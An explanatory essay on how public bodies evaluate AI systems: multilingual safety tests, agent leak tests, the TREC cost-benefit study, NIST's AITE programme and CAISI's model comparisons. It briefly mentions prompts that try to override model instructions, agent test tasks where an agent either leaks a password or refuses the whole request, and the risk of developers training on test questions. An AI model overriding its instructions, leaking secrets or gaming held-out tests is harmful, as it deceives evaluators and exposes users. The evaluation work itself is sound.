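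*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language test, which examined whether two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, responded safely to prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, and to attempts to override their instructions. The institutes translated 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran the prompts through the models on Moonshot. Each institute then graded the answers in one to three languages, and a third model graded them too.

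For both models, the share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English figure, and usually somewhat lower. The cause of the gap is uncertain. A lower score in Telugu, for example, could reflect weaker safeguards, a clumsy translation, poor Telugu from the model, or a stricter grader. Some translated prompts kept English names, which mixed two languages in one question. Most languages had few graders, and some graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. If bilingual graders had marked a sample of answers in both English and their own language, the institutes could have estimated how much of the gap came from grading.

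Differences within one type of harm are even less certain, because three of the five types had only 100 prompts each. If those prompts were a random sample of such requests, a score of 80% would have a standard error of four percentage points.

Most of the institutes graded answers that Singapore had generated, so the exercise largely tested translation and grading. Only Japan and Australia ran the models again, Japan in Japanese and Australia in Mandarin, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. Vij and colleagues considered repeated runs in English and Japanese consistent enough to base the analysis on one run per language, but they list the single run as a limitation and recommend several runs.

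### What the agent test measured

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The fraud and leak tests had 158 tasks in English and eight other languages. In one kind of task, a user asks an agent to post tweets from a file, and one tweet contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or asks what to do. It fails if it publishes the password or refuses the whole request.

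The software tools in these tasks only simulated their effects, so an agent could not transfer real money. This made the test safe but less realistic. In deciding which parts of the tools' code to translate, the institutes followed the usual practice of programmers in each language.

Pass rates are harder to compare across languages because they divide passes by all tasks, including those graders could not judge after a technical failure. If an agent passes 110 of 158 tasks and graders cannot judge another 20, its pass rate is 70%, although it passed 80% of the tasks they could judge. An agent that often fails to operate its tools in Farsi would therefore look less safe in Farsi, even if it never did anything harmful.

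Two language models also graded the agents, and the institutes counted how often each disagreed with the human graders. The humans could see the models' verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree. The count also excluded disagreements about the type of failure. If a human graded the agent as having carried out part of a fraud and a model graded it as having carried out all of it, this was not counted as a disagreement because both verdicts were fails.

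Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* reports that when people and models disagreed, one reason was that they judged the task and its context differently. For instance, whether an agent may forward a colleague's phone number depends on who is asking and why. For the cybersecurity tests, Seah and colleagues analysed whether the scores were also affected by the wording of prompts and by bugs in the virtual machines (simulated computers) on which the agents worked.

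Singapore and South Korea then ran their own test on data leaks. They agreed on the main features of the agent and the grading criteria, but each built its own test environment to see whether that would change the findings. This is closer to what metrology institutes do than the network's language test was, because each country produced its own measurements as well as its own grades.

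## Finding out whether a public evaluation paid off

A public evaluation can produce reliable scores and still cost more than it is worth. Few organisers have checked. The fullest attempt is a 2010 study of TREC, NIST's annual test of search engines. Rowe and colleagues at RTI International, a non-profit research institute, carried it out with NIST funding.

### A world without TREC

Rowe and colleagues compared the years 1991 to 2009 with an imagined world without TREC (a counterfactual). They assumed that nobody would have set up a similar programme. Their interviews suggested that another agency might eventually have done so, but they found no public discussion of such a plan in the early 1990s. If a substitute had appeared in 2000, say, researchers would have had some of TREC's later benefits anyway.

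In earlier studies of NIST programmes, people estimated how much time and money the programmes had saved them. Search researchers could not do this for TREC, because many of them would have done different research without it. Rowe and colleagues therefore used contingent valuation, a method that environmental economists use to value things without a market price, such as clean air. They asked respondents whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount to the value of their organisation's research, then raised the amount after a "yes" or lowered it after a "no".

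The amount came from the formula

amount = (*M* + *N* × *V* × *P*) × *X*.

*M* is the yearly membership fee of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data. *N* is the number of search researchers the respondent could speak for, *V* is the yearly cost of one researcher (about $146,000), and *X* is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. *P* started at 50%. At the questionnaire's $20,000 company fee, a firm with ten researchers and eight years of use would first see about $6.0 million. Answering "no" would lower *P* to 25% and the amount to $3.1 million, while answering "yes" would raise them to 70% and $8.4 million.

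People's answers to such questions tend to depend on the first figure they see. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The usual remedy is to show each person a single figure and vary it between people, but that needs a larger sample. The survey also listed four ways respondents' research might have suffered without TREC before the question about value, and nobody had to pay the amount they named.

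### Three to five dollars for each dollar spent

The table gives the results in millions of 2009 dollars. The second column adds an estimate for organisations that did not answer.

| | Reported by respondents | With extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to companies | 90.2 | 125.9 |
| Benefits to universities and public laboratories | 14.8 | 27.1 |
| Total benefits | 105.1 | 153.0 |
| Total costs | 30.0 | 30.0 |
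| Benefits after discounting | 53.3 | 80.7 |
| Costs after discounting | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | 3.35 | 5.07 |

Discounting gives less weight to later years. At the US government's rate of 7% a year, a dollar in 2009 counts as 30 cents in 1991.

Running TREC cost $29.0 million. NIST paid $11.2 million, DARPA $5.9 million, and other government bodies, including the National Security Agency and the CIA, $10.1 million. Universities and other organisations paid most of the rest. Participants spent another $1.0 million on travel and fees. Rowe and colleagues left out participants' working time, reasoning that participants would have spent it on research anyway.

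The cost figures have flaws. One passage puts the cost of running TREC at $41.7 million, but the items listed beneath it add up to $29.0 million. If the higher figure were right and the timing of the spending were the same, the benefit-to-cost ratios would fall to about 2.4 and 3.6. The accounts also show no government spending in 1997, though the conference took place that year.

### Who put a value on TREC

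The survey drew 404 responses, and Rowe and colleagues used the 93 from people who said they worked for US organisations. They recruited respondents through the mailing lists of TREC and of the main professional society for search research, and offered a chance to win an iPod. The questionnaire ended for anyone who had never used TREC's resources. They accept that many respondents probably took part because they had benefited from TREC.

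Even these respondents did not value all the tracks equally. Of those who had used the original search track, 77% called it very important to their research, compared with 16% for the spam track. A funder could use such differences to decide which tracks to keep, but the study did not calculate each track's costs and benefits.

The dollar figures depend on very few people. Only 13 respondents at US search companies gave a value for past benefits, and their answers ranged from $0.1 million to $27.6 million. The average was $6.5 million, with a standard error of about $2.8 million. The largest answer equals about a quarter of all the benefits respondents reported. Without it, the lower ratio would be roughly 2.5.

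Rowe and colleagues extrapolated by assuming that organisations that did not answer had gained as much per dollar of research spending as those that did. The respondents' employers accounted for 58% of research spending among the companies on RTI's list and 47% among the universities. The assumption is probably too generous, since people who had gained a lot had more reason to answer. The lower ratio is calculated as if everyone else gained nothing. It also excludes researchers abroad, whose valuations total about $38 million before correcting for colleagues who valued the same organisation's research.

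TREC would have covered its costs even if respondents had overstated its value threefold. It was therefore probably worth the money, but the ratio is only a rough guide. NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 25th Anniversary Symposium*, a 2016 speech, repeats the claim of $3 to $5 per dollar and correctly limits it to benefits for researchers, but does not mention that the researchers had supplied the valuations.

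### Web users and Hal Varian's doubt

The benefits to people who search the web could be far larger. The survey asked researchers to imagine using a 2009 search engine on a 1999 computer to search the 1999 web. On average, they thought it would find what they needed 215% faster than a 1999 engine, and they credited TREC with 32% of the improvement.

Americans spent an estimated 8.6 billion hours using search engines from 1999 to 2009. Rowe and colleagues calculated that the same searches would have taken 18.6 billion hours if the engines had not improved, and attributed up to 3.15 billion of the hours saved to TREC. Even at one dollar an hour, that saving would be worth 30 times the total benefits respondents reported for their own organisations.

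Rowe and colleagues sensibly left the hours out of the ratio, because the percentages were guesses and people would have searched less if search engines had been slow. The figures are also ambiguous. A search that is 215% faster takes less than a third of the time, but the report describes it as taking about half.

Comments by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, also give reason to doubt the 32%. He had written that TREC "revitalized research on information retrieval", and in an interview for the study he praised NIST for recognising that the field's data sets were too small and its methods not standardised. But he added that TREC had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies. By 2008, popular search engines claimed to index at least 20 billion pages. The period he described covers most of the decade for which the respondents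 gave TREC a third of the credit.

Varian also described an earlier case in which TREC's influence is easier to trace. Around 1994 Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked Varian who knew about search techniques. Through that enquiry, Brewer found a formula that William Cooper, a retired Berkeley researcher, had published at TREC, and used it as the basis of the Inktomi search engine.

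### Old and new systems on the same test

Test scores provide a second kind of evidence, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of TREC's value. Chris Buckley, Amit Singhal and Mandar Mitra tested each year's improvements to search systems on the original 1992 collection. The documents, topics and judgments stayed the same, so higher scores could not be the result of easier questions. According to Rowe and colleagues, the three researchers found that most systems had improved significantly by 1997. Their own system, SMART, had improved by an average of 20% to 25% a year, enough to double a score in three to four years.

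However, developers had years to study the 1992 collection, so some of the gain may reflect tuning to it. The comparison also cannot show how much SMART would have improved without TREC, because computers became faster and researchers had other sources of ideas.

### Published gains that did not add up

By contrast, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, found little evidence that this kind of search had become better over the next decade. They collected results on TREC data from papers at two leading conferences, covering 1998 to 2008 for one and 2004 to 2008 for the other. Dozens of experiments in these papers had reported improvements, often statistically significant ones.

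The explanation was weak baselines. A baseline is the system researchers compare their new method against, and they choose it themselves. Suppose the median system at the original TREC scored 0.25 on a collection and the best scored 0.33. A researcher who improves on a baseline of 0.20 to reach 0.24 can truthfully report a 20% gain, although the new system scores below the original median. A second researcher can start from the same 0.20 with a different method and report another gain. Armstrong and colleagues found that baselines often scored below the median system from the original TREC, and that only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic system from the original TREC.

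The two findings are compatible because they cover different years. Progress may have been fast until about 1997 and then stalled, at least for searches of fixed collections. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, found no overall gain on TREC's original search task from 1998 to 2008. NIST ended that task in 1999. Neither finding covers commercial search engines, which could have improved by other means.

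NIST publishes all the teams' scores at the conference, so nobody can make a weak result look good by comparing it only with a weaker baseline. Researchers who use the data afterwards face no such check. But Armstrong and colleagues could detect the problem only because hundreds of researchers had used the same collections. Nearly ten years later, Lin (2018) complained that search researchers still compared their results with cherry-picked rivals. He thought reviewers at a leading language technology conference would reject such papers, because researchers in that field carried a table of the best earlier results from one paper to the next.

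### What speech and language research gained and lost

Church and Hestness have no doubt that Charles Wayne's insistence on evaluation left speech and language research better off. They consider evaluation far better than settling debates by the opinion of the highest-paid person in the room.

But they fear that the literature is becoming "a giant leaderboard", where publication depends on the numbers and authors no longer need to explain why a method works. In 1969, Pierce complained that researchers learned nothing definite from their systems. A field that measures its methods but rarely explains why they work could have a similar problem.

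Church had helped make evaluation routine in language research. In 1993 he and others started a small workshop to make room for research based on large collections of text. It grew into a major conference, and he later wrote that the movement had been so successful that it left little room for anything else. The research that people abandoned because it did not suit a metric is hard to count, and RTI's study of TREC does not include it.

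### Lane's method for judging AI standards

RTI began its study 16 years after the first TREC conference, too late to record how researchers worked before TREC. Julia Lane, an economist and NIST associate, recommends collecting such data before an intervention begins. Her proposal, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026), is about written AI standards, but evaluators could use much of it for public tests.

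Lane starts with a "theory of change", an account of how an intervention is supposed to work. For a standard, it runs through five stages:

1. Inputs include experts' time and existing research.
2. Activities are the drafting and agreement of the text.
3. The output is the published standard.
4. The main outcome is adoption, which evaluators might estimate from downloads, citations and surveys.
5. Goals include faster innovation, lower costs and trustworthy AI systems.

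Standards bodies can easily count the first three, but a standard has no value if nobody uses it. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, Lane says that asking for standards will produce plenty of them but won't ensure that anyone adopts them.

The evaluator then needs a counterfactual, which might be a different standard or no standard. Companies that adopt a voluntary standard may already be more careful than those that don't, so Lane suggests comparing changes over time in the two groups, a method known as difference in differences. This removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups, but the estimate can still be wrong if the adopters would have improved faster even without the standard.

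She also recommends independent evaluators and warns that a study may fail because there are too few cases or too many other influences. Results may take a long time to appear, and in agricultural research the return on an investment most often took 11 to 20 years. She is less cautious in asserting that standards developed with their users "inevitably" increase innovation and trust, since an evaluation should test whether they do. Nobody appears to have applied the method to an AI standard yet.

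### Applying the method to TEVV-Athlon

TEVV-Athlon, NIST's draft framework for organisations that want to design their own AI evaluations, would be a suitable first case. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version, so there may still be time to collect baseline data before organisations adopt it.

The draft and NIST's advice to users are outputs. The outcome to measure is whether organisations use the framework and make better decisions as a result, such as fixing a chatbot before launch. The goal might be for fewer people to receive wrong advice. Counting downloads would show little, because an organisation can download the framework and ignore it.

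Suppose 40 cities already run chatbots that answer questions about parking permits. NIST could choose 20 at random to receive help with the framework immediately, while the others wait a year. Random selection would prevent self-selection. The cities' own evaluation scores could not be used to measure success, because the framework lets each city design a different test. Independent assessors would have to check a sample of answers from all 40 cities by the same rules, before and after the first 20 receive help.

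If the share of wrong answers fell from 12% to 7% in the first group and from 12% to 9% in the second, the estimated effect of the framework would be two percentage points. A simple before-and-after comparison would give an estimate of five. Even the two points might be due to chance. If the change typically varied by four points from city to city, the standard error of the estimate would be about 1.3 points, and halving that error would take 160 cities.

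## Running public capability tests on general-purpose models

In July 2026 NIST began to test large AI models on sealed data, as it does with face recognition software. NIST (2026) announced the programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 27 July. Its first three tests are for vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text.

### Data providers and model providers

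Organisations can join AITE as data providers or model providers. A data provider supplies a data set that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it. In return, it learns how well leading models do on its own problem without having to run a test. For example, a maker of gene-sequencing machines could find out, without publishing its machines' output, whether any model can check that output. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data.

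The evaluation period opened in August 2026, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST promises to treat data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for material that is sensitive but not secret. However, NIST's road map (2026) lists sufficient security for controlled operational data as a feature of the finished programme, so the programme may not be able to accept the most sensitive data until then.

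The road map has four phases:

1. NIST accepts very few additional tests and models, and uses them to practise working with outsiders.
2. It accepts a small number and widens the range of tasks and metrics.
3. It accepts a large number.
4. It keeps growing and adapts to new needs.

NIST has set no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on outside interest. In the early phases, it chooses data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much impact it expects. It tests models in the order they are submitted. NIST wants to eventually have hundreds of tests that run automatically. It publishes each model's name with its scores, as it does for face recognition.

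### Quantum dots, genomes and public safety

A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that can hold single electrons and may be useful in quantum computers. To tune one, researchers adjust voltages and read a chart of how the dot's electrical response changes, which takes expert intuition and a lot of trial and error. In the AITE test, a model receives a small piece of such a chart and gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. NIST (2026) produced the reference answers with a physics-based algorithm, and four experts independently checked them by eye. The score, called the mean squared error, is the squared difference between each probability and its reference value, averaged over the three probabilities and all 641 images. A perfect score is 0.

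The genome test concerns variants, places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome. To test their products, developers of sequencing methods need sets of variants that experts have carefully verified. The model receives an image of sequencing data for a small region, with a list of supposed variants, and labels the whole list correct or incorrect. NIST (2026) selected difficult regions because huge stretches of the genome contain no variants. The metric is the average, over 10,000 trials, of the miss rate (accepting a list that contains a mistake) and the false alarm rate (rejecting a correct list).

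In the public safety test, a model sees three frames from a video and answers whether they show evidence of a public safety event. The videos are scripted, and the camera is mostly at a distance. There are 3,000 trials, and the metric is the normalised detection cost from NIST's speaker tests. NIST (2026) set the cost of a false alarm at 20 times the cost of a miss and the share of real events at 1%, which gives

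cost = P_miss + 1,980 × P_fa.

These weights are surprising for emergencies. NIST explains that a false alarm makes a dispatcher review images unnecessarily, while a miss leaves the dispatcher with no alert. A model that caught every event but raised a false alarm in one of every 1,000 quiet scenes would score 1.98, about twice as bad as a model that never reported anything.

### Results from one example model

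NIST's *AITE Overview* describes an open-source model from autumn 2025, which NIST calls "Example Model 1". In August 2026, Example Model 1 was still the only model in NIST's *AITE Test Results*, and no outside entrant appears to have become public since. The last column of the table gives the score of a simple rule that ignores the images.

| Test | Metric | Example model (95% interval) | Simple rule |
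|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | At most 0.22, giving all three states equal probability |
| Genome variant curation | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.5, always giving the same answer |
| Public safety events | Normalised detection cost | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 1, never reporting an event |

The model did worse than the simple rule on the first two tests. On the quantum dot test, it may be poorly calibrated. If the reference answers are close to certain, a model that always names one state with complete confidence and is right 60% of the time would also score about 0.27, because each confident mistake carries a penalty of 0.67. The genome result is odder because the model would have scored 0.439 with all its answers reversed, so its answers contain some information about the truth. The model may have swapped the meanings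 of the answers, or there may be a mistake in the scoring.

The public safety score looks excellent but is hard to reconcile with the formula. A single false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the cost, so if the score follows the formula, the model must have raised no false alarms while catching 93% of the events. NIST may instead have used different weights or posted the cost before normalising it. In the latter case, the normalised cost would be 6.88, nearly seven times the cost of never reporting an event. NIST could settle the matter by publishing the miss and false alarm rates.

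NIST calculates the intervals by bootstrapping, which means scoring many random resamples of the trials and measuring how much the score varies. The intervals indicate how the model might perform on similar images. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, but thinks some generalisation might become possible once AITE has many tests.

### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models

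AITE depends on volunteers. CAISI does not need the developer's help to test an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. The US government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, which it did from September 2025 until its reports stopped in 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first comparison, in which CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best US model led on almost all of the 13 benchmarks that measured performance. In software engineering and cybersecurity, it solved over 20% more tasks, in relative terms, than the best DeepSeek model. On SWE-Bench Verified, in which models fix real problems in open-source software, the best US model scored 66.7% and the best DeepSeek model 54.8%, a gap of about 12 percentage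 points.

In December 2025 CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics. CAISI's figures are more mixed. Kimi did no better than V3.1 on one cybersecurity benchmark, but on the other it scored 50.5%, compared with 36.7% for V3.1. On a set of 58 mathematics problems, Kimi scored 93.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8%, a difference of less than one problem.

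To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined the results of many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method from educational testing that works much like NIST's GLMM. CAISI gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks on which DeepSeek V4 had an even chance.

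CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5 and was therefore eight months behind. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. In PortBench, CAISI's own test, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% on it, against 60% for Opus 4.6. On a restricted set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 scored 46%, against 63% for Opus 4.6. Contamination may have raised DeepSeek's scores on public tests, but DeepSeek may also have reported the tests on which its model was strongest.

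The Decoder concluded from CAISI's findings that the gap between the countries kept widening. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The table gives percentages from that assessment. The standard errors are mostly between one and five percentage points.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview (US) | GPT-5.5 (US) | GLM-5.2 (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) |
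|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 70.5 | 39.3 | 32 |
| PortBench (software) | 80.1 | 78.0 | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 89.6 | 81.0 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 83.0 | 79.0 | 74.5 | 73.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 92.9 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 97.1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 97.7 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 96.4 |
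| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 95.0 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 95.7 |

The website Live in the Future objects that an average lag hides large differences, and suggests that the gap could be weeks in mathematics and more than a year in cybersecurity. The table supports the general point, since the Chinese models nearly match the American ones in mathematics but score little more than half as much on PortBench. But the guess about cybersecurity did not hold for GLM-5.2, which CAISI found level in that field with Opus 4.6, a model released only four months earlier.

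### Cost per task

In 2025 CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. The model was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that CAISI deliberately chose a smaller US model to match DeepSeek's performance and acknowledged the limits of the comparison.

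The result had changed by May 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI had excluded US models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Excluding these models is a sensible way to find what a buyer could use instead, but it makes the comparison depend on how OpenAI prices a single model.

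Whether DeepSeek V4 or GPT-5.4 mini was cheaper depended on the task. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million new input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50. If both models use the same number of tokens, a short puzzle with 1,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output costs 7.1 cents on DeepSeek V4 and 9.1 cents on GPT-5.4 mini. A long document with 100,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output costs 19.1 cents on DeepSeek V4 and 9.8 cents on GPT-5.4 mini. In practice, one model may also need many more tokens than the other, so CAISI compared the cost of whole tasks.

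When comparing costs, CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out what users spend on failed attempts. If every attempt costs $1 and a model solves half its tasks, each solution costs $2 on average. CAISI also used the developers' token prices, although it ran DeepSeek V4 on its own servers. Live in the Future points out that companies hosting the model themselves, for instance on Chinese chips, have quite different costs.

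CAISI gave no cost comparison for Kimi K2 Thinking or GLM-5.2, which is a serious omission for buyers. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators found in November that Americans were using Chinese open-weight models because of their low cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price.

### Keeping questions from a closed model's developer

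The leading American models, unlike the face recognition software that NIST tests, normally run on servers that their developers or cloud companies control, so a tester has to send the questions to those servers. A developer that kept the questions could work out the answers and train its next model on them.

CAISI kept control of its test questions when testing some developers' models but not others. It downloaded the weights of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 and ran both on its own cloud-based servers, so neither Chinese company saw the questions. It queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so the PortBench tasks left its control, though the hidden test cases that determine the score did not need to be sent. No public evidence shows that anyone has misused the tasks. If someone did, later American models would gain an advantage over Chinese ones.

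The most secure way to keep test questions from a developer is for it to hand over the model's weights, and AITE's protection for submitted models is meant to make this acceptable. But the weights are among the developer's most valuable assets, and a leak could not be undone. The tester also needs enough hardware to run the model. A contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions costs far less, but the tester cannot easily check whether the developer obeys it. Writing new questions for every round, as in DARPA's speech tests, works even if the developer keeps the old ones, but it is expensive and makes rounds harder to compare.

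Even an open-weight model may be hard to test when it first comes out. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Kimi K3's release, before Moonshot AI was due to publish the promised weights. Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their cybersecurity tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability relied on one benchmark of 41 tasks and was less precise than those for other models.

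### Prompts, tools and computing budgets

It may matter little who runs a plain question-and-answer test. The research organisation Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond results with developers' published scores and found differences of 0.4 points for Qwen 3, 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.7 for Mistral Large, all small enough to be due to chance.

Prompts can still change scores substantially. CAISI ran the mathematics benchmarks for its GLM-5.2 assessment with a prompt from Z.ai, the model's developer, that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt, a larger difference than any gap between the Chinese and American models in the mathematics rows of the table.

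An agent's score also depends on the software that lets it use tools, and on how long it may work. CAISI gave all the models the same basic agent program, which comes with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. It limited their work in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Total input is much larger than unique input because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 400,000 unique input tokens, with a total input of 20 million, uses 792,000 weighted tokens. That is within PortBench's limit of one million but over SWE-Bench Verified's limit of 500,000. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, tools and budgets.

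Testing every model with the same set-up makes the comparison fairer, but it can understate the ability of a model whose developer trained it with other tools. Tuning the set-up for each model avoids this, but it takes much more staff time, and the tester may tune some models better than others. Repeating the test at several budget limits would show whether the ranking depends on the limit, but it multiplies the computing bill.

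CAISI also ran less demanding checks, reproducing Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test to make sure that it was running GLM-5.2 properly. These were useful because CAISI used a compressed version of the model, the one that Z.ai appeared to offer customers. They cannot show whether the agent tools suited the model.

For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Ordinary customers use versions with the safeguards on, which may refuse some of the same tasks and score lower.

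### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when nearly all leading models get top marks and it can no longer be used to tell them apart. This can happen within months. On OTIS-AIME, a set of 30 advanced school mathematics problems, DeepSeek R1 scored 58.3% and GPT-5 scored 91.9% in CAISI's 2025 results. GPT-5.5 scored 100% in the May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4. On the 55 PUMaC problems, the best and worst models in the table are 2.2 points apart, or about one problem.

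The obvious remedy is a harder test. The best model in the table scores 80% on PortBench, which still leaves some room for improvement, but experts have to write such tests and will soon have to replace them. NIST plans to add more complex tasks to each AITE test as models improve. Scores on the new version won't be comparable with those on the old one unless some models are tested on both.

CAISI compares models over time by linking old and new benchmarks. If several models have been tested on both, their results show how much harder the new questions are, and CAISI can then place a model tested on only one of them on the same scale. For GLM-5.2, it analysed 15 benchmarks and 35 models together, including older benchmarks that it had left out of the main results. The method avoids running every model on every benchmark, but it assumes that a single ability explains performance on all of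 them. A model that is strong at mathematics but weak at programming does not fit that assumption well.

### Long agent tasks

Longer tasks cost more to build and repeat. The Kimi K3 assessment included "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers on which an agent must carry out a 32-step attack. Experts built the network, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish the attack. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each using up to 100 million tokens.

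Kimi K3 succeeded in one of its ten attempts, while the two most successful models succeeded in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, and that of the model with seven successes from 35% to 93%. Roughly halving these ranges would take about 40 attempts per model.

Partial credit gives more information about each attempt. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. But some steps may be much harder than others, and a half-finished job may be useless to a user. Partial credit also complicates cost comparisons. CAISI left PortBench out of its cost figures for DeepSeek V4 because the agency's method could not yet handle scores between pass and fail.

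Grading takes little human work if software can check the result. PortBench runs hidden test cases on the program the model has rewritten, so CAISI does not need a person to grade each attempt, though somebody still has to write the test cases. A person or another language model has to judge work that has no single correct result, such as a market analysis. CAISI already uses a model to grade FrontierScience, but the answers there are short. Keller and colleagues list how to validate language-model judges and use them reliably among the open questions in AI measurement.

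A tester can also save money by running only some of the tasks. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on part of CTF-Archive, a collection of 285 cybersecurity challenges, and used item response theory to estimate that it would score 32% on the whole collection. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, with a standard error of 2.9 points, but CAISI gave no margin of error for the DeepSeek V4 estimate, so readers cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 was better on these challenges.

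## Access, money, speed and independence at the frontier

CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 without its developer's help, but it needs the developer's consent to test a leading American model before release. It also needs staff, computers and time, and outsiders learn the results only if the government lets it publish them.

Private testers face most of these problems too, so a public evaluator has to offer something they cannot. In principle it has four advantages. It does not compete with the developers or depend on their fees, its staff can use classified information, and the law can give it rights that no private firm has. It can also run the same programme for decades, as NIST has done with its face recognition tests.

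### Neutrality and classified knowledge

The test of GLM-5.2 illustrates why neutrality is useful. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. If Anthropic had published the same result, readers could have suspected it of trying to make a rival look bad.

However, the centre is not neutral between countries. Its mission, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A buyer in Brazil or India might therefore want a second opinion on its comparisons of American and Chinese models, and can repeat the tests that use public benchmarks.

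It has become harder to assume that the centre is neutral, even between American firms. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which the government had designated a supply-chain risk. There is no public evidence that the dispute has affected any score.

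Other agencies do most of the classified work. CAISI leads only "unclassified evaluations", although it coordinates with the intelligence agencies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capability. In a letter to the White House, US Senator Budd (2026) explains that these three agencies also set the threshold at which the order covers a model. The NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

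### Five voluntary agreements

The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with it in 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, and the centre renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let the centre test models before and after release and do related research.

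CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, but few are public. The five assessments it has published since September 2025 were all of Chinese models. In May, the Commerce Department also deleted a web page about the three new agreements and gave no explanation.

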